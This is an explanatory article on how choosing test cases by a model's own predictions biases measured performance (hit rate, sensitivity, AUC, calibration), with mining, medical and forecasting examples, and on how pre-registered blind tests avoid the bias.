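# Testing a predictive model against later outcomes when the model chooses where to check

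## What goes wrong when a model picks its own test cases

A predictive model estimates something not yet observed, such as whether a block of rock holds ore, a patient has cancer, or a borrower will repay. People test such a model by comparing its predictions with later outcomes. This works well when the cases with known outcomes resemble the rest. It can go badly wrong when people use the model's output to choose which cases to examine, because the examined cases then differ from the rest in the very predictions being tested.

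Suppose a mining company divides a property into 10,000 blocks of rock, and a model scores each block for the likelihood of ore. Drilling every block costs too much, so the company drills the 100 with the highest scores, finds ore in 90 of them, and reports that the model is 90 percent accurate. The count is correct, but a claim about the model's accuracy also covers the other 9,900 blocks, and the 100 holes give no direct evidence about those.

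The full data, which the company never sees, might look like this made-up example. The model "flags" a block when it predicts ore there. All 100 drilled blocks are among the 500 flagged ones.

| | Ore | No ore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 600 | 8,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

### The basic terms

The target population is the full set of cases that a performance claim covers, here all 10,000 blocks. The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be positive (400 of 500, or 80 percent). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model flagged (400 of 1,000, or 40 percent). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the model did not flag (8,900 of 9,000, or nearly 99 percent).

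The company's 90 percent is the hit rate in the top fifth of the flagged blocks. It overstates the hit rate for all flagged blocks and gives no information about sensitivity. A naive estimate, which treats the checked blocks as a random sample, would put sensitivity at 100 percent, because the company drilled only flagged blocks and so could not find any ore the model missed. Accuracy, the share of all blocks that the model classifies correctly, is not much help either, because it is 93 percent here and a model that never flagged anything would reach 90 percent.

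To check or verify a case is to observe its true outcome. The reference standard is the accepted procedure for finding that outcome, such as a drill core for rock or a biopsy for cancer. A test is out-of-sample if its outcomes played no part in building or tuning the model. In a blind test, someone fixes the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, and the people checking the cases do not know the predictions. A test can have both properties and still cover only cases the model picked. The company could seal its predictions in advance and hire a drill crew that has never seen a score, and the 100 blocks would still be the ones the model scored highest.

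The important quantity is the selection probability, the chance that a given case gets checked. In the company's programme, this probability is one for 100 blocks and zero for the other 9,900. In a probability sample, cases are drawn by chance and every case has a known selection probability above zero.

Results from a copper mine in Chile show that a high hit rate at chosen sites can accompany a high miss rate overall. A paper in *Track 1*, the AI track of the World Mining Congress 2026, describes drilling guided by a deep-learning model, in which 11 of 11 holes struck high-grade copper. It also reports a blind comparison over the eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, using models trained only on earlier data. One version of the new method missed 71.8 percent of the mineralization at a cut-off of 0.5 percent copper, compared with 83.2 percent for Kriging, the standard technique for interpolating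 grades between drill holes. The drilling and blind-comparison results are compatible because the first measured hits in the most promising spots and the second measured misses.

### Four ways a model can settle what gets checked

The bluntest way to select cases is a hard cut-off on the score. The textbook example in medicine is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood. Doctors typically recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on cancer in men below it, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, however, planned a biopsy at the end of the study for every man, whatever his PSA, according to SWOG, an American cancer-trials network. *sensitivity and specificity of prostate specific antigen*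 reports that the 4 ng/ml cut-off caught only 20.5 percent of the cancers in that trial. The Chilean drilling also followed a cut-off. The *Track 1* paper explains that the drilling targeted zones where the new model's estimate of contained copper differed from the Kriging estimate by at least 60 percent.

A lottery weighted by the score is less extreme, because low-scoring blocks can still be drawn. If the chance of drilling is proportional to the score, a block with a score of 0.8 is eight times as likely to be drilled as a block with a score of 0.1. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use such a lottery to reduce the number of labels needed to test machine-learning models. They draw each test case with a probability proportional to its expected loss, where loss is a numerical measure of how wrong a prediction is. As long as every probability is above zero, this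 is a probability sample, and the analyst can use the known probabilities to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Without that correction, the results can make the model look better or worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues warn that testing a model where it is least certain will probably overstate its loss, because those cases tend to be harder than average.

Often the model's predictions are only advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes predictions given to judges, clinicians and caseworkers, who make the final decision. How much they rely on the predictions varies a great deal, and in one large pilot the caseworkers mostly ignored them. The probability that a case is selected then depends partly on the model's score and partly on factors nobody recorded.

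This matters even for the hit rate, which otherwise holds up fairly well. If the company drilled 100 of its 500 flagged blocks at random, it would expect 80 hits, the right answer for flagged blocks. Now let geologists choose the 100, using the flags and their own reading of the outcrops. If they read well, the hit rate climbs above 80 percent and the model gets credit for the geologists' skill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* draws the same line in medicine: when only the test result decides who gets the reference standard, the test's predictive values stay unbiased, but when other patient information also counts, they do not. (With a graded score the safe version of the rule applies at each score level. The top 100 blocks are a poor guide to all 500 even if no geologist interferes.)

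Unrecorded information can cause worse problems than an inflated figure. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart muscle, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Without advice from the models, doctors chose whom to send for catheterization, the invasive procedure behind the definitive diagnosis. They based their choices partly on the ECG and partly on symptoms and blood tests that the models were not given. The ECG can be normal in some forms of the disease.

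Suppose that 5 percent of patients with a normal ECG have such a hidden form, and that doctors test 60 percent of those who have it, because of their symptoms, but only 5 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among the tested patients are (0.05/0.95) × (0.60/0.05), or a probability of 39 percent, compared with about 2 percent among the untested. A model trained only on tested patients will therefore treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

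Something like this seems to have happened in the hospital data. Schubert and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Three models trained on catheterized patients scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting which of these patients would have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among untested patients, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. Untested patients have no catheterization result, so the models had to be scored on a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days, and the drop is not a clean measure of the bias. But the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Models trained elsewhere, on forms of heart attack that tend to show more clearly on the ECG, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and outcome.

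Finally, checking can run in repeated rounds, with each round's results steering the next. Canadian Mining Journal's *AI could cut mineral exploration drilling by fivefold, says Stanford's Jef Caers* describes a system that moves its planned drill sites as information comes in, instead of filling in a grid. The chance of drilling a given block then depends on what earlier holes found. It also matters which model is retrained between rounds. Kossen and colleagues retrain a second, "surrogate" model that helps pick the test cases, and leave the model under evaluation unchanged. If a company instead retrains the model under evaluation, outcomes from the early rounds are no longer out-of-sample for later versions. A hundred holes drilled in five rounds of twenty are then small tests of five different models, and the overall success rate doesn't belong to any one of them.

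### One problem under several names

In medicine, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem in 1983. Doctors now call it verification bias, the error that arises when a test's result affects who receives the reference standard. It has also been called work-up bias, referral bias and validation group bias, the last in *The effect of validation group bias on screening tests* (1985), a paper on screening for coronary disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes partial verification, where some patients never get the reference standard, from differential verification, where some get a different one.

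Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, a term that D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits to Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their paper, *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), starts from bail hearings, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge has released him. This is harder than the medical case because the missing outcome never happens, whereas an undiagnosed tumour exists whether or not anyone takes a biopsy. D'Amour met the same difficulty as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that wanted to improve its small-loan decisions with machine learning. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record,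 so the company could find out if the model was too strict but not if it was too lenient.

Spatial statisticians call this preferential sampling, and the standard treatment is a 2010 paper by Peter Diggle and colleagues. For example, *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) notes that sites near a source of air pollution are more likely to be chosen for measurement than sites far away. Diggle's model uses a single coefficient to relate the density of measuring sites to the level of the quantity being measured. When that coefficient is zero, the sampling is not preferential.

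Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, proved that in a broad version of Diggle's model of preferential sampling, ordinary least squares still recovers the effect of every explanatory variable and gets only the intercept wrong. This result helps someone who wants to know how pollution changes with altitude, but it is much less useful for estimating an average level, such as a success rate.

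Kossen and colleagues use another name, sample-selection bias, for the bias that arises when the model under evaluation helps choose the test data. They say it does far more harm in testing than in training. Researchers had long let models choose their training data but had neglected to do the same for test data, and Kossen and colleagues suggest this may be because they lacked a suitable correction for the bias.

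### Checking to find and checking to measure

Model-guided checking can still be reasonable, because checks can be expensive, slow and sometimes harmful to health. Kossen and colleagues mention scientific labels that take expert researchers weeks of laboratory work. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) calls the bias a common problem in imaging research and traces it to reference tests that are invasive or expensive. In a large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, doctors performed angiography on only 57 of the 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly so. Their decision not to test the other 74 was understandable, since angiography is invasive and those patients probably did not need it.

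A check can serve to find something, such as ore, a tumour or a borrower who will repay, or to measure how good the model is. Checking where the model expects success suits the first purpose, but measurement needs cases that represent the whole target population, including the unpromising ones. The Chilean holes worked well for finding copper, adding 7,700 tonnes to the mine's Measured resource, worth about $64 million in the ground by the *Track 1* paper's estimate. One of them also led geologists to reinterpret a fault that they had taken for the edge of the deposit. But the *Track 1* paper also lists the drilling programme as part of the model's validation, and "11 of 11" is weak evidence of how good the model is, because the model selected the targets. The denominator also needs explaining, because the text counts twelve completed holes.

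Finding ore and testing the model compete for the same drilling budget. In the example of the 10,000 blocks, 100 holes in the highest-scoring blocks find ore 90 times. A hundred holes placed at random would find it about 10 times, and only about 5 of them would land in flagged blocks, too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. No company would drill at random for long, but one might drill 80 holes in the best prospects and place the other 20 at random. It would find ore roughly 16 fewer times than if it drilled all 100 in the highest-scoring blocks, but it would get its first direct evidence, though limited, about the 9,500 blocks that the model left unflagged.

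## How large the bias is and which way it runs

The gap between a naive performance figure and the true one has an exact formula. To derive it, give every case in the target population a loss, which for a yes-or-no prediction can be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let R be 1 for each case that someone checks and 0 for every other case, and let f be the share of cases that someone checks. The naive estimate of the mean loss is the total loss on the checked cases divided by their number. That equals mean(R × loss) / f, where the mean runs over the whole population. Subtracting the true mean loss gives

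naive mean loss − true mean loss = [mean(R × loss) − f × mean(loss)] / f = Cov(R, loss) / f

The quantity in square brackets is the covariance between R and the loss. If the model errs more on the checked cases than on the rest, the covariance is positive and the naive figure makes the model look worse than it is. If the model errs less on them, the covariance is negative and the naive figure makes it look better.

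Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives this identity for the average of any quantity and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. It needs no assumption about how people chose the cases, only that the recorded outcomes are correct. Meng also splits the covariance into parts, so that

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and the loss, and σ is the standard deviation of the loss across the population. The middle factor depends only on the share of cases checked. It is 1 when that share is half and about 10 when it is 1 percent, so a weak correlation can produce a large bias when the share is small.

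In Meng's example, the 2016 US presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's voting intention and intending to vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible voters, would estimate his vote share no better than a random sample of about 400.

The bias is zero if the company checks every block (f = 1) or if the loss is the same everywhere (σ = 0). Otherwise it is zero only when ρ is zero, meaning the model errs as often on the checked blocks as on the rest. If the company picks blocks at random, ρ is zero on average, but in a single draw from N blocks it typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 blocks.

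Nobody can compute ρ from the checked cases alone, because it also depends on the losses in the unchecked ones. But people who know how the cases were chosen can often work out its sign.

### A worked example

Suppose the mining company takes its model to a second property, again with 10,000 blocks of which 1,000 hold ore. The model does less well here, flagging 500 blocks of which only 300 hold ore. The company also changes its drilling programme, and now drills all 500 flagged blocks and a random 2 percent of the other 9,500. Of those 190 extra holes, 14 hit ore, which is the expected number.

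| | Ore, whole property | No ore, whole property | Ore, drilled blocks | No ore, drilled blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 700 | 8,800 | 14 | 176 |

An analyst who treats the 690 drilled blocks as a random sample gets these figures:

| Measure | True | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 95.5% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 46.8% |
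| Accuracy | 91% | 69% |

A model that misses seven in ten ore blocks seems to miss almost none, and a model that rarely raises a false alarm seems to raise one at more than half of the barren blocks. This layout of checks is common in medicine. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers validating algorithms that search health records for a disease often read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags, but only some of the other patients' charts, or none.

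The identity accounts for the error in the accuracy estimate. The model is wrong on 900 of all 10,000 blocks, a mean loss of 0.09, and on 214 of the 690 drilled blocks, a mean loss of 0.31. The covariance between drilling and loss is 0.0214 − 0.069 × 0.09, or about 0.0152. Dividing it by the share of blocks drilled (0.069) gives the gap of 0.22 between the two means. The correlation ρ between drilling and loss is 0.21, about twenty times the size typical of a random draw.

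The apparent sensitivity and specificity can be calculated from the true odds and the ratio of the drilling rates. The company drills 100 percent of flagged blocks and 2 percent of unflagged ones, a ratio of 50. This ratio multiplies the odds behind sensitivity and divides the odds behind specificity. The true odds that the model flagged an ore block are 300 to 700. Multiplying by 50 gives 15,000 to 700, or an apparent sensitivity of 95.5 percent. The true odds that it left a barren block unflagged are 8,800 to 200. Dividing by 50 gives 176 to 200, or an apparent specificity of 46.8 percent. Even if the company drilled flagged blocks at only twice the rate of the others, a true sensitivity of 30 percent would still appear to be 46 percent.

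The shortcut works only if the drilling rate depends on the flag alone. In that case the analyst can also correct the bias by reversing the calculation, since the company knows both drilling rates.

The hit rate is correct because it covers only flagged blocks, and the company drilled all of them. The identity holds inside any subgroup, and f is 1 within the flagged group. As on the first property, the top-scoring blocks alone would be a poor guide. If the company drilled only the top 100 and found ore in 85, the naive hit rate would be 85 percent, but only 54 percent of the other 400 flagged blocks would hold ore.

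Accuracy is a weighted average of the hit rate (60 percent) and the share of unflagged blocks that are truly barren (92.6 percent). Flagged blocks make up 5 percent of the property but 72 percent of the holes, so naive accuracy gives the hit rate too much weight and comes out too low. If the model were right more often about flagged blocks than about unflagged ones, the same drilling programme would make naive accuracy too high.

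### Easy cases, hard cases and chosen outcomes

Checking can favour cases other than the flagged ones. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a model that gave each case its exact probability of being positive. The model called a case positive when this probability exceeded one half. Its true hit rate, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy were all 0.75, and its AUC was 0.84. Corbin and colleagues then hid some outcomes under five rules.

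When outcomes stayed visible at random, all the estimates stayed accurate. When outcomes were more likely to stay visible for cases near the model's cut-off, where it was least sure, the hit rate, sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all fell to 0.63 and the AUC fell to 0.68. When outcomes were more likely to stay visible for cases far from the cut-off, the first four measures rose to 0.85 and the AUC rose to 0.91. The model and the population were the same throughout, so a reader who saw only the AUC could judge the same model mediocre or excellent, depending on which outcomes stayed visible.

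The remaining two rules made the chance of seeing an outcome depend on the outcome itself. This can happen when people decide where to check using information the model never had, as with the doctors who chose patients for catheterization partly by their symptoms. The hit rate fell from 0.75 to 0.61 when every negative outcome but only half the positive ones were visible, and rose from 0.75 to 0.86 when every positive outcome but only half the negative ones were visible.

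Sensitivity and specificity did not change under either rule, because sensitivity is calculated only from actual positives and specificity only from actual negatives, and the losses within each group were random. Accuracy did not change either, but only because this model's sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal. The hit rate was biased here, although it was not in the drilling example.

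Calibration follows the same pattern as the hit rate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the cases it scores at 0.7 turn out positive. As long as checking depends only on information the model has, checked and unchecked cases with the same score resemble each other, so the checked cases give an accurate measure of calibration. Corbin and colleagues found this for both the hard and the easy cases, though with less precision at scores where few outcomes remained. When checking depended on the outcome, the perfectly calibrated model seemed to overstate the risk if positives were missing and to understate it if negatives were missing.

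### A working model that seems to decay

A useful model can change which outcomes people observe, which can lower its measured performance. Hospitals order many laboratory tests whose results are easy to predict. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to spot such tests, one each for hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), troponin I (a marker of heart damage) and sodium.

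They then simulated a deployment on 10,000 orders from 2020 for each test. If the model predicted either a normal or an abnormal result with near certainty, an alert advised the doctor not to order the test, and the simulation deleted the result.

The results that remained came disproportionately from patients with uncertain predictions. The AUC measured on these results was up to 20 percent below its true value, although the models had not changed. A team that monitored only this figure might discard a model that was working as intended. The simulation assumed that doctors followed every alert, and the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital where they ignored some.

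The drop in observed AUC can grow and then shrink as the number of alerts rises. Corbin and colleagues withheld a random 5 percent of the alerts so that a few easy cases still produced results. As they lowered the certainty needed for an alert from 0.99 to 0.51, the observed AUC fell and then rose back towards the true value. At 0.51, nearly every order would have triggered an alert, so most of the remaining results came from the withheld 5 percent, which is close to a random sample.

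### When only the highest scores get checked

The US Internal Revenue Service chooses which tax returns to audit using a model that predicts filing errors. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) examines how this kind of selection affects a ROC curve, which shows how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the area under this curve.

In each simulation, Cook drew 1,000 cases, about half of them positive, and kept the 500 with the highest scores. For the strongest classifier he tried, the average AUC was 0.830 on a random sample and 0.719 on the half he kept. For a weak one, it fell from 0.590 to 0.553. The drop was larger with real data on white wines. A model that separated good wines from the rest had an AUC of 0.83 on all 1,665 test wines but 0.60 on the half it rated highest.

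The AUC falls because removing the low scores removes the easiest comparisons between a positive and a negative case, which are those between a high score and a very low one. The remaining cases have more similar scores and are harder to rank. Corbin and colleagues saw the AUC rise when they favoured easy cases because their rule kept both ends of the score range, and so kept the easy comparisons, whereas Cook's kept only the top.

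Cook proves that the same selection raises sensitivity and lowers specificity at any fixed cut-off above the selection threshold. (The paper's verbal explanation reverses the two directions, but the proof is clear.) So a company can report a high sensitivity and a poor AUC from the same holes, and both figures can be wrong.

If people check some low-scoring cases too, the naive AUC can be higher or lower than the true one. When the model gives a yes-or-no flag instead of a graded score, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the drilling example, it would rise from a true 0.64 to a naive 0.71. But for a flag with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, it would drop from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same programme.

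The table shows the direction of the error for three ways of choosing what to check, assuming that checkers use only the model's output. The last column follows the simulation by Corbin and colleagues.

| Measure | Flagged cases checked at a higher rate | Only the highest scores checked | Mostly doubtful cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Correct | Too high | Too low |
| Sensitivity | Too high | Too high, often 100% | Too low |
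| Specificity | Too low | Too low, often 0% | Too low |
| Accuracy | Moves towards the hit rate | Either way | Too low |
| AUC | Either way | Usually too low | Too low |
| Calibration | Correct at each score | Correct, but only for high scores | Correct at each score |

The extreme values in the middle column occur when every checked case is a flagged one, as on the first property.

### The optimizer's curse

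When a model predicts an amount, such as the grade of ore in a block, and a company drills where the predicted amount is highest, the predictions for the drilled blocks tend to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. A block can rank near the top because it is rich or because the model overestimated it, so overestimates are more common among the top-ranked blocks than among blocks in general. This happens even if the errors average zero across the property.

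Suppose the blocks' true values and the model's errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is the true value plus the error, so predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 100 of the 10,000 predictions average about 3.77. Because values and errors vary equally, on average half of any high prediction comes from the true value and half from error. The true values of those 100 blocks therefore average about 1.88.

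*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the bias from picking the best-measured of several proposed changes to an AI system. On fresh test data, the expected overstatement is the product of three quantities: the share of the variation in measured values that is noise, the standard deviation of the measured values, and the number of standard deviations by which the winner exceeds the average. For the top 100 blocks this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.67, or 1.88 again. The overstatement is larger when predictions are noisier or selection is stricter.

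The bias can be substantial even with few options. With three equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, the one that looks best will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the one that is best, but it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure for a separation of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54 and attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation.

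A high hit rate can easily occur alongside disappointing values. In the example with normal distributions, let a block count as ore if its true value exceeds 1, as about 16 percent of all blocks do. About 88 of the 100 blocks with the highest predictions pass this test, so the company can truthfully report a high hit rate even though those 100 blocks hold only half the predicted value. A block predicted at 3.77 can have a true value far below that and still count as ore.

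The choice of blocks was still sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, explains that in decisions generally, the optimizer isn't necessarily choosing badly, but the estimated value of the choice is too high. In the example, halving every prediction corrects the average prediction for the top 100 without changing the ranking of the blocks. Some models already make this kind of adjustment during training.

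However, a model that is well calibrated across the whole property may still be poorly calibrated at the top of the list. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the past data come from random assignment, and the analyst evaluates on separate data. The optimizer still picks a treatment in a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong, so the predicted gain can be arbitrarily large while the real gain is zero. The case is artificial, but simple regression models with many variables can go wrong in a similar way.

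### Comparing two models on one model's sites

Companies often want to know whether a new model beats the one they already use, but the outcomes they have usually come from sites that the old model chose. Comparing the models on those sites gives a biased result, and the bias can favour either model.

Fertility clinics have this problem because they learn whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they transfer it. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* reports a simulation of two models that are equally good over all embryos, each with an AUC of 0.76. The first model's AUC was 0.59 on the embryos it selected. The second model's AUC on those embryos was 0.74 when the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.25, and 0.66 when the correlation was 0.75. Selection had narrowed the range of the first model's scores much more than the second's.

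The new model's advantage was larger when the two models agreed less and when selection was stricter. A clinic that selects embryos very strictly is especially likely to conclude that a new AI model beats its own experts when it does not.

A new classifier's AUC can exceed its true value when another classifier chose the test cases. Cook simulated two strong classifiers with uncorrelated scores and let one of them choose the test cases. The other's AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.936, but this rise depends on an extreme set-up in which the two scores together almost determine the outcome. When the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the AUC fell to 0.800, still well above the 0.719 that an equally strong classifier obtained on cases it had chosen itself. Cook concludes that the direction of the bias is unclear when another classifier chose the data.

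Simple counts can make one of two equally good models look better on one measure and worse on another. For example, a rival model on the second property might also flag 500 blocks, of which 300 hold ore, matching the company's model. The two models might agree on 150 flagged blocks, of which 120 hold ore. If the company drills only the 500 blocks that its own model flagged, the rival's naive hit rate is 120 out of 150, or 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for the company's model. But the rival's naive sensitivity is 120 out of 300, or 40 percent, compared with 100 percent. A supporter of either model could therefore choose a measure that favors it, even though both have a true hit rate of 60 percent and a true sensitivity of 30 percent.

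Choosing blocks by their predicted amounts favours the rival model, because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose the earlier example had a second model whose errors were just as large as the first model's but independent of them. At the 100 blocks where the first model's predictions are highest, those predictions are too high by 1.88 on average. The second model's predictions there are right on average, because its errors didn't affect which blocks were chosen. The mean squared error at those blocks is about 4.1 for the first model and 1 for the second, although it is 1 for both over the whole property.

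Changing the test cases can also overturn a published ranking. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) revisits several models designed to learn causes, which other researchers had tested on data from experiments that disable single genes. On a less biased set of test cases, these models did no better than standard methods such as Lasso, a form of regression that uses only associations, and some did worse.

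## Fixing the predictions before anyone looks

Anyone who can choose the test cases or the measure after seeing the results can make a model look better than it is. A blind test removes that freedom by requiring people to make and record their choices in a fixed order. The order for the mining company would be as follows.

1. State the target population and the claim, for example that the model flags 40 percent of the ore blocks among all 10,000. Otherwise the company could drill the top 100 blocks and announce later that the test only ever concerned those.
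2. Freeze the model. The company stores the code, the settings and the fitted model, and changes nothing until the test ends. Otherwise results from the early holes could shape the model that the later holes are supposed to test.
3. Record a prediction for every block, including the 9,500 that the model would leave alone. Ore in a block with no recorded prediction can't count as a miss. The full list also gives the numbers of flagged and unflagged blocks, which any later correction needs.
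4. Deposit the file with a third party, or publish its hash (explained below). Nobody can then quietly edit a prediction when the drill results come in.
5. Define the outcome, the threshold and the waiting time, and deposit these too. The definition covers what grade of rock counts as ore, how deep the crew drills, and how long the company waits for a laboratory result. This prevents anyone from moving the bar to suit the results.
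6. Only then choose which blocks to drill, preferably with some element of chance. If the modellers knew the sites earlier, they could put all their effort into those sites and neglect the rest.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar routine for machine learning, with one deposit before training and another before testing. Before the first deposit, researchers may check the data for missing values or odd ranges, but may not examine how the inputs relate to the outcome. Machine-learning researchers tried the routine on an example problem, and several might have reported biased results without it.

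The choice of threshold can greatly change how accurate a model appears. In the earlier example with normally distributed values, 88 of the 100 blocks with the highest predictions counted as ore at a cut-off of 1, but only about 43 of them would at a cut-off of 2. Hofman and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers predicted how widely social-media posts would spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts was close to 100 percent accurate, largely because so few posts get that many, while a model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first.

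### What a deposit can prove

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters from a file of any length. Changing a single prediction changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company can publish the hash, keep the predictions secret during drilling, and release the file afterwards so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If the file is short enough for someone to guess its contents, adding a line of random characters before computing the hash protects it.

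Someone other than the company has to record the date of the predictions. Hofman and colleagues point to OSF and AsPredicted, two registration sites that time-stamp each plan. Both let authors keep a plan private, so a company could deposit ten sets of predictions and reveal only the set that did best. The company can rule this out by announcing beforehand which deposit counts.

A deposit also can't show what its authors had already seen. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which tests decision models against market prices, does much to address this. The researchers wrote their plan before any model output existed. Before running the models on 2026 data, they recorded a hash covering the plan, the settings and the analysis code. A software lock on the 2026 prices checks that hash, and a log records each time anyone reads the prices.

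*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) reports that the researchers had planned to test on future data but switched to a recent past period to meet a deadline. All five events in that period had happened, and the prices were public, before they first froze their plan. They say they read none of the test prices before the final freeze, and acknowledge that this claim rests on their own records.

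The same researchers also fixed some of their conclusions in advance. One question was whether market notices help a language model to forecast. If most of the improvement came from times without any notices, the researchers had to say so in their report and could not credit the notices. Few blind tests fix the wording of their conclusions in advance, but doing so would stop a company from finding a flattering explanation for any drilling result.

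The safest outcomes to test against are ones nobody can know yet. Undrilled rock is nearly as safe as a future event, provided nobody has old drill results from the same ground.

### Blinding the people who check

Blinding has to cover both the people who collect outcomes and the people who judge them. A crew that knows the model flagged a block may drill deeper there, or try again after an empty hole. A geologist who knows about the flag may classify a borderline sample as ore.

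Searching harder at flagged sites biases the results even if nobody records anything false. Suppose the company checks all 10,000 blocks on the first property, where the model's true sensitivity is 40 percent, and one hole finds the ore in 70 percent of the blocks that hold it. If the crew drills one hole in every block, it finds ore in 280 flagged blocks and 420 unflagged ones. The measured sensitivity is still 40 percent, because the crew misses the same share of ore in both groups.

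If the crew drills a second hole in every flagged block where the first found nothing, with the same 70 percent chance of finding any ore that is there, it finds ore in 364 flagged blocks in total. The apparent sensitivity rises to 46 percent, and the measured hit rate rises from 56 to 73 percent, closer to the true 80 percent. But the comparison with unflagged blocks is now unfair, because those blocks got no second hole.

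To prevent this, the company can give the crew a list of sites in random order, without scores, and require the same depth and number of holes at each. The laboratory can receive samples under code numbers and apply the written threshold. These measures fail if the company drills only flagged blocks and the crew knows it, because an order to drill then reveals the prediction. The list therefore has to include enough unflagged blocks that the crew can't reliably tell which ones the model flagged.

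### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Early outcomes can be a biased sample of all outcomes. Take 100 events that each have a 30 percent chance of happening this year, with no month more likely than another. By the end of June, about 15 will have happened. Those are the only cases with a known outcome, since the rest could still happen before the year ends. Judged on those cases alone, a forecaster who correctly gave each event a 30 percent chance seems far too cautious.

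The Brier score measures the size of this effect. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The forecaster averages 0.49 on the cases settled by June and about 0.21 over the full year.

The forecasting platform Metaculus handles this problem by averaging a forecaster's score over the whole planned life of a question and entering zeros for the time after an early answer. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can settle early only if the answer is yes. Without the zeros, a forecaster could gain by predicting nearly 100 percent at first and lowering the figure later. For a single set of predictions, it is simpler to wait until every deadline has passed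 and then score all the cases together.

Some outcomes will remain unknown. If a laboratory loses the samples from 50 of 500 flagged blocks, and 360 of the other 450 hold ore, the hit rate among all 500 lies between 72 and 82 percent. The plan should state beforehand how the company will report such losses, because reporting 80 percent, the rate among the 450, as the rate for all 500 assumes that the lost samples were like the rest.

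A short waiting time can also leave too few outcomes for a clear answer. The electricity study replayed earlier forecasts in 64-day windows to see how often a test of that length would be conclusive. After a later refit, one of its hypotheses met its criterion in 23 percent of the windows and was inconclusive in the rest.

### Keeping later information out of the model

Leakage occurs when information about the outcomes reaches the model before it makes its predictions. Hofman and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Test cases can end up in the training data, an input can reveal the outcome, or a model of past events can use data from after the forecast date. Researchers can also keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results. In mineral exploration, a satellite image might show the drill pads of an earlier campaign, clustered where that campaign found ore.

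Freezing a language model does not rule out leakage, even when the test uses events after the model's training cut-off date. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ForecastBench* that published cut-off dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer information. A model that can search the web may also find pages written after the event.

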